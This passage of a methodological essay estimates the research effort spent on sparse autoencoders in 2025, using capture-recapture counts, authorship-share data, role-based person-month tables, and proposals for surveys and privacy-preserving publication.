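Suppose the true number of SAE researchers is 300. Half are very visible, each with a 60% chance of being on the first list and a 35% chance of being on the second. For the other half, the chances are 20% and 5%. On average the lists would again have 120 and 60 names, but they would share 33, and the formula would give 216. That estimate is 28% too low, and nothing in the lists would reveal the error.

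Nobody can test these assumptions directly, according to earlier work cited in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of fatal accidents at work in Norway. A third list helps because an estimator can then see whether two of the lists overlap more than expected. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three lists for that reason. For SAEs, the third list could be the people who committed code in 2025 to repositories that use SAELens.

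Adding more lists doesn't account for people who have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a company researcher who trains SAEs on internal models, publishes nothing and commits only to private code.

#### Two small tests with real names

Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on its disappointing SAE results falls within the period and has eight authors. Four of them (Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy and McDougall) are among the 161 people on the paper list. Chapman's formula estimates the total at 162 × 9 ÷ 5 − 1, or about 291 people, so about 130 would be missing from the list.

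The sparse coding entry allows a second test. Besides the outputs, it has a line of "some names" that lists nine people, and six of them, including Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, wrote none of the listed outputs. With three matches out of nine, the formula gives an estimate of 404 people, 243 of them missing.

Both lists are tiny, and neither is a random sample of SAE researchers. One more match in the first test would lower 291 to 242, and one fewer would raise it to 364. The lists are still better than a guess, because they show that the page misses at least half of each of two groups of people who had good reason to be on it.

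The estimate therefore uses 130 missing people as its middle value and 243 as its high value. The low value is 10, the number of people in the two tests who are known to be missing.

Some of these people are probably fellows. If MATS fellows worked on SAEs as often as in summer 2024, about 32 did so in the two cohorts within the period. In summer 2024, 40 of 90 fellows had no listed paper, and the same share of 32 gives about 14 unlisted SAE fellows. The low value is zero, if every SAE fellow is already on the page, and the high value is 32, if none is.

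### Step 4: Assign months and shares of time by role

Nobody publishes how researchers divide their hours. *National research assessment exercises* (2018), a study of Italian universities, did not adjust productivity for actual research time because there was "a complete lack of data" on individuals. An estimate has to assume a share of time for each role, so the first step is to sort people into roles.

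#### What an author's name shows

Authorship is weak evidence of how much time someone spent on a paper. Patience, Galli and colleagues (2019), in *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, asked close to 6,000 highly cited researchers which of 25 activities deserve authorship. Answers varied widely, even among people with the same discipline and experience. Most would include someone who drafted the manuscript, analysed the data or proposed the ideas, but thousands also valued supervising or commenting on the manuscript.

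The order of names gives more information about each author's share of the work. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) uses 46,910 statements in which applicants for Canadian doctoral and postdoctoral awards reported how much of the work they had done on each of their papers. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%. On papers with three, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%. These sum to 155%, so people overstated their share. Scaled down to 100%, they become 50%, 26% and 24%. On papers with four or more authors, the share tends to rise again for the last author.

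Equal shares fitted these claims worst, missing them by an average of 32.5 percentage points. Other rules for dividing credit did better. In harmonic counting, which *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit* proposes as a fairer division, author number *i* of *n* receives

(1/*i*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

For three authors, harmonic counting gives 55%, 27% and 18%, close to the scaled claims. But its average error over all papers was 22.7 points, compared with 20.2 for the best rule tested. Part of that error comes from the overclaiming itself. Harmonic counting also fails on *Circuit Tracing*, where it gives Joshua Batson, the last of the 27 authors, 1% of the credit, although he is one of the eight core contributors.

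Contribution statements are better when they exist. The one in *SAEBench* (2025) lists Adam Karvonen and Can Rager as co-leads, two people as supervisors and one as helping with project management. The other ten authors built particular parts, such as a single metric or the website for browsing results. Karvonen worked on seven of the eight metrics. The statement covers the roles of all 15 authors but not their hours.

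#### The roles and their values

Using author order and these two papers' own markings, the 161 people fall into three groups:

- 43 lead authors. These are the 35 first authors, the seven other core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, and Rager.
- 20 mentors. These are the 19 people who come last on an author list and lead nothing else, and Samuel Marks, whom the SAEBench statement names as a supervisor.
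- 98 middle authors, who are everyone else.

This sorting is sometimes wrong. Nora Belrose, for example, is the second of two authors on three papers and counts as a mentor, but the Canadian claims suggest that second authors of such papers do about 38% of the work after scaling. These errors matter less in a total than in a statement about one person.

The table gives low, middle and high values for the average person in each role. Months cover only work within the period.

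| Role | People | Months active | Share of time | Person-months, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | 43 | 3 / 6 / 9 | 40% / 60% / 90% | 155 |
| Middle author | 98 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 5% / 20% / 50% | 78 |
| Mentor | 20 | 4 / 8 / 12 | 3% / 8% / 20% | 13 |
| Fellow not on the page | 0 / 14 / 32 | 2.3 / 4 / 6 | 50% / 80% / 100% | 45 |
| Anyone else not on the page | 10 / 116 / 211 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 10% / 25% / 50% | 116 |
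| Total | | | | 407 |

The values for lead authors are the least documented. Six months at 60% allows for people who also take courses, teach or run a second project, and for papers that began before December 2024.

The middle value for middle authors is 0.8 person-months each. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* cites a survey in which authors in fourth place or later usually contributed less than 10% of the work. If a lead author worked 3.6 person-months on a paper, and that was half of the total, as in the Canadian claims for three authors, the paper took 7.2 person-months. Ten percent of that is about 0.7. Second authors on short lists do more than this, and people near the end of a list of 15 probably do less.

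For mentors, 8% is close to the 3 hours a week that MATS fellows reported. For fellows, ten weeks is 2.3 months, and six months allows for the part of an extension that falls before December 2025. Fellows whose papers are on the page already count as lead or middle authors. The last row includes both company researchers who may have worked on SAEs nearly full time and students who tried the method for a few weeks, so 25% for four months is only a compromise.

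As a check, the first three rows sum to 246 person-months for 41 outputs, an average of six per output. That seems reasonable for a list that includes short posts as well as large papers.

### Step 5: Combine the ranges

Multiplying all the low values gives 66 person-months, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 1,820. The true figure is almost certainly between them, but this range is too wide to be useful because each end requires every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

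A simulation gives a narrower range. It draws each input at random from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this several thousand times to show how much the total varies. With only a few main uncertainties, the same can be done on paper. The first step is to change one assumption at a time, for every role at once, while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Total with low values | Total with high values |
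|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 202 | 748 |
| Months active | 207 | 707 |
| Number of people not on the page | 256 | 559 |
| Time of Anthropic's researchers | 407 | 603 |

The share of time affects the estimate most, slightly more than the number of months does. Most of its effect comes from people who did not lead anything. Raising the share from low to high adds about 176 person-months for middle authors and 186 for the unlisted people in the last row of the roles table, compared with 129 for lead authors.

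The last assumption needs explaining because the roles table treats company staff like everyone else. It gives *Circuit Tracing*'s 27 authors a combined 44 person-months. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 40 FTEs at Anthropic under interpretability, and the company's published work on circuits uses transcoders. If those researchers spent half the year on such work, they would contribute 240 person-months, and the total would rise to about 600. Some of the increase may count unlisted people twice.

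The same problem appears on a smaller scale at Google DeepMind. The roles table implies about 7 person-months for the March 2025 post's eight authors, while the estimate from the team's own announcements was 12 to 45. The method therefore probably undercounts people who worked on SAE research full-time, and the true total is more likely to be above 407 than below it.

Because the inputs multiply, their errors combine as ratios. Each total in the table is divided by 407, and the logarithm of that ratio is squared. The squares are added separately for the low side and the high side, and the square root of each sum is converted back to a ratio and applied to 407. This gives a range of roughly 140 to 1,070 person-months, or 12 to 89 FTE.

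This calculation treats the four errors as independent. An estimator who overestimates shares may well overestimate months too, which would make the true range wider. But the calculation also moves every role's share up or down together, which exaggerates the effect of the assumption about shares and tends to widen the calculated range. It isn't obvious which problem is larger.

#### Comparison with the public band

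The middle estimate of 34 FTE is below the Shallow Review's range of 50 to 100, and the version with more time at Anthropic just reaches the bottom of that range. Reaching the upper half would require high values for two or more assumptions at once, such as long projects and many unlisted people.

The reviewers may have counted people instead of time. The roles table has 43 lead authors and about 14 unlisted fellows, and these roughly 57 people probably had an SAE project as their main work for part of the year. Counting each as one FTE would give a figure inside the band, but their time adds up to only about 200 person-months, or 17 FTE.

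The band includes transcoders and crosscoders. Excluding them lowers the middle estimate to about 360 person-months and removes most of the possible upward correction for Anthropic, whose circuits work uses transcoders. For SAEs in the strict sense, 30 FTE is therefore a better central figure than 50.

### How to make the estimate checkable

#### Snapshots and rules

An estimator should save a dated copy of each source. For example, *SynthSAEBench* and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* both cite SAEBench with 14 authors, while the Shallow Review lists 15. The extra person is Demian Till, whom SAEBench's contribution statement credits with part of one metric. Without a saved copy, someone who rebuilt the list from those citations would be one name short and wouldn't know whether they had made a mistake.

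The estimator should publish the inclusion rule and the decision on every output. Papers are public, so a list of 43 titles marked "in" or "out" reveals no private information. Two people should make the decisions separately and report how often they disagree. If they disagree about four of the 43, readers can work out how much those four change the total. Publishing the count after each step (230 slots, 162 people, 161 after the rule) lets someone else find where their own result first differs.

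#### A short survey

The largest uncertainty is also the easiest to reduce by asking people. One question would remove most of it: "In which months between December 2024 and November 2025 did you work on sparse autoencoders or close variants, and roughly what share of your working time did you spend on them in those months?"

Middle authors are the best group to ask about their time, because the assumed shares put their total anywhere from 20 to 196 person-months. If 25 of the 98 answered, and their answers had a standard deviation of one person-month, the average would have a standard error of 0.2 person-months. The group's total would then be known to within about 40 person-months either way, a range less than half as wide as the present one.

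The Canadian applications are a useful model for the form. Applicants chose a range of ten percentage points from a menu, which is easier than giving an exact number. A survey of SAE researchers should split the lowest range, though, because mentors who spend 2% and 9% of their time would otherwise give the same answer.

Answers will probably be too high. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre's three-author claims were 55% too high in total, and if people inflated their time as much, a reported 31% would mean 20%. But the applicants were competing for selective awards, so they had more reason to exaggerate than someone answering an anonymous survey. They were also estimating their part of a joint project, not a share of their own week. The correction is therefore better used for a low estimate than as a standard adjustment. A second check is to ask two coauthors of a paper how long the whole project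 took and compare their answers.

People who have left SAE research may be less likely to reply, and they probably spent less time on it. The estimator should report the response rate separately for each role, and also compute the total using the low value for everyone who didn't answer.

#### Names and totals

Matching names across grants, fellowships, code and papers produces a file listing who paid each person, when they changed jobs and an outsider's estimate of how much of their week they spent on a method. The combined file can do harm that the separate records don't. An employer or funder could mistake "0.8 person-months" beside a name for a measurement of that person's time, when it is only the average for everyone in the middle of an author list. European data protection law can also apply to the file, even though its sources are public.

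The published version should therefore give totals by role and the method used to reach them, without a row for each person. Small groups should also be merged, because a row for "mentors at one company" with two people in it would identify both. The Canadian researchers handled more sensitive data in a similar way, collecting each applicant's claims in confidence and publishing averages by author position.

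The estimator still needs the name file during the work to remove duplicates. A second person should check a random sample of its matches against the sources, and the estimator can then publish the error rate and delete the file. Anyone who doubts the total can rebuild the list from the dated snapshots. People on the list should be able to see and correct their own entries on request, which would also improve the estimate.
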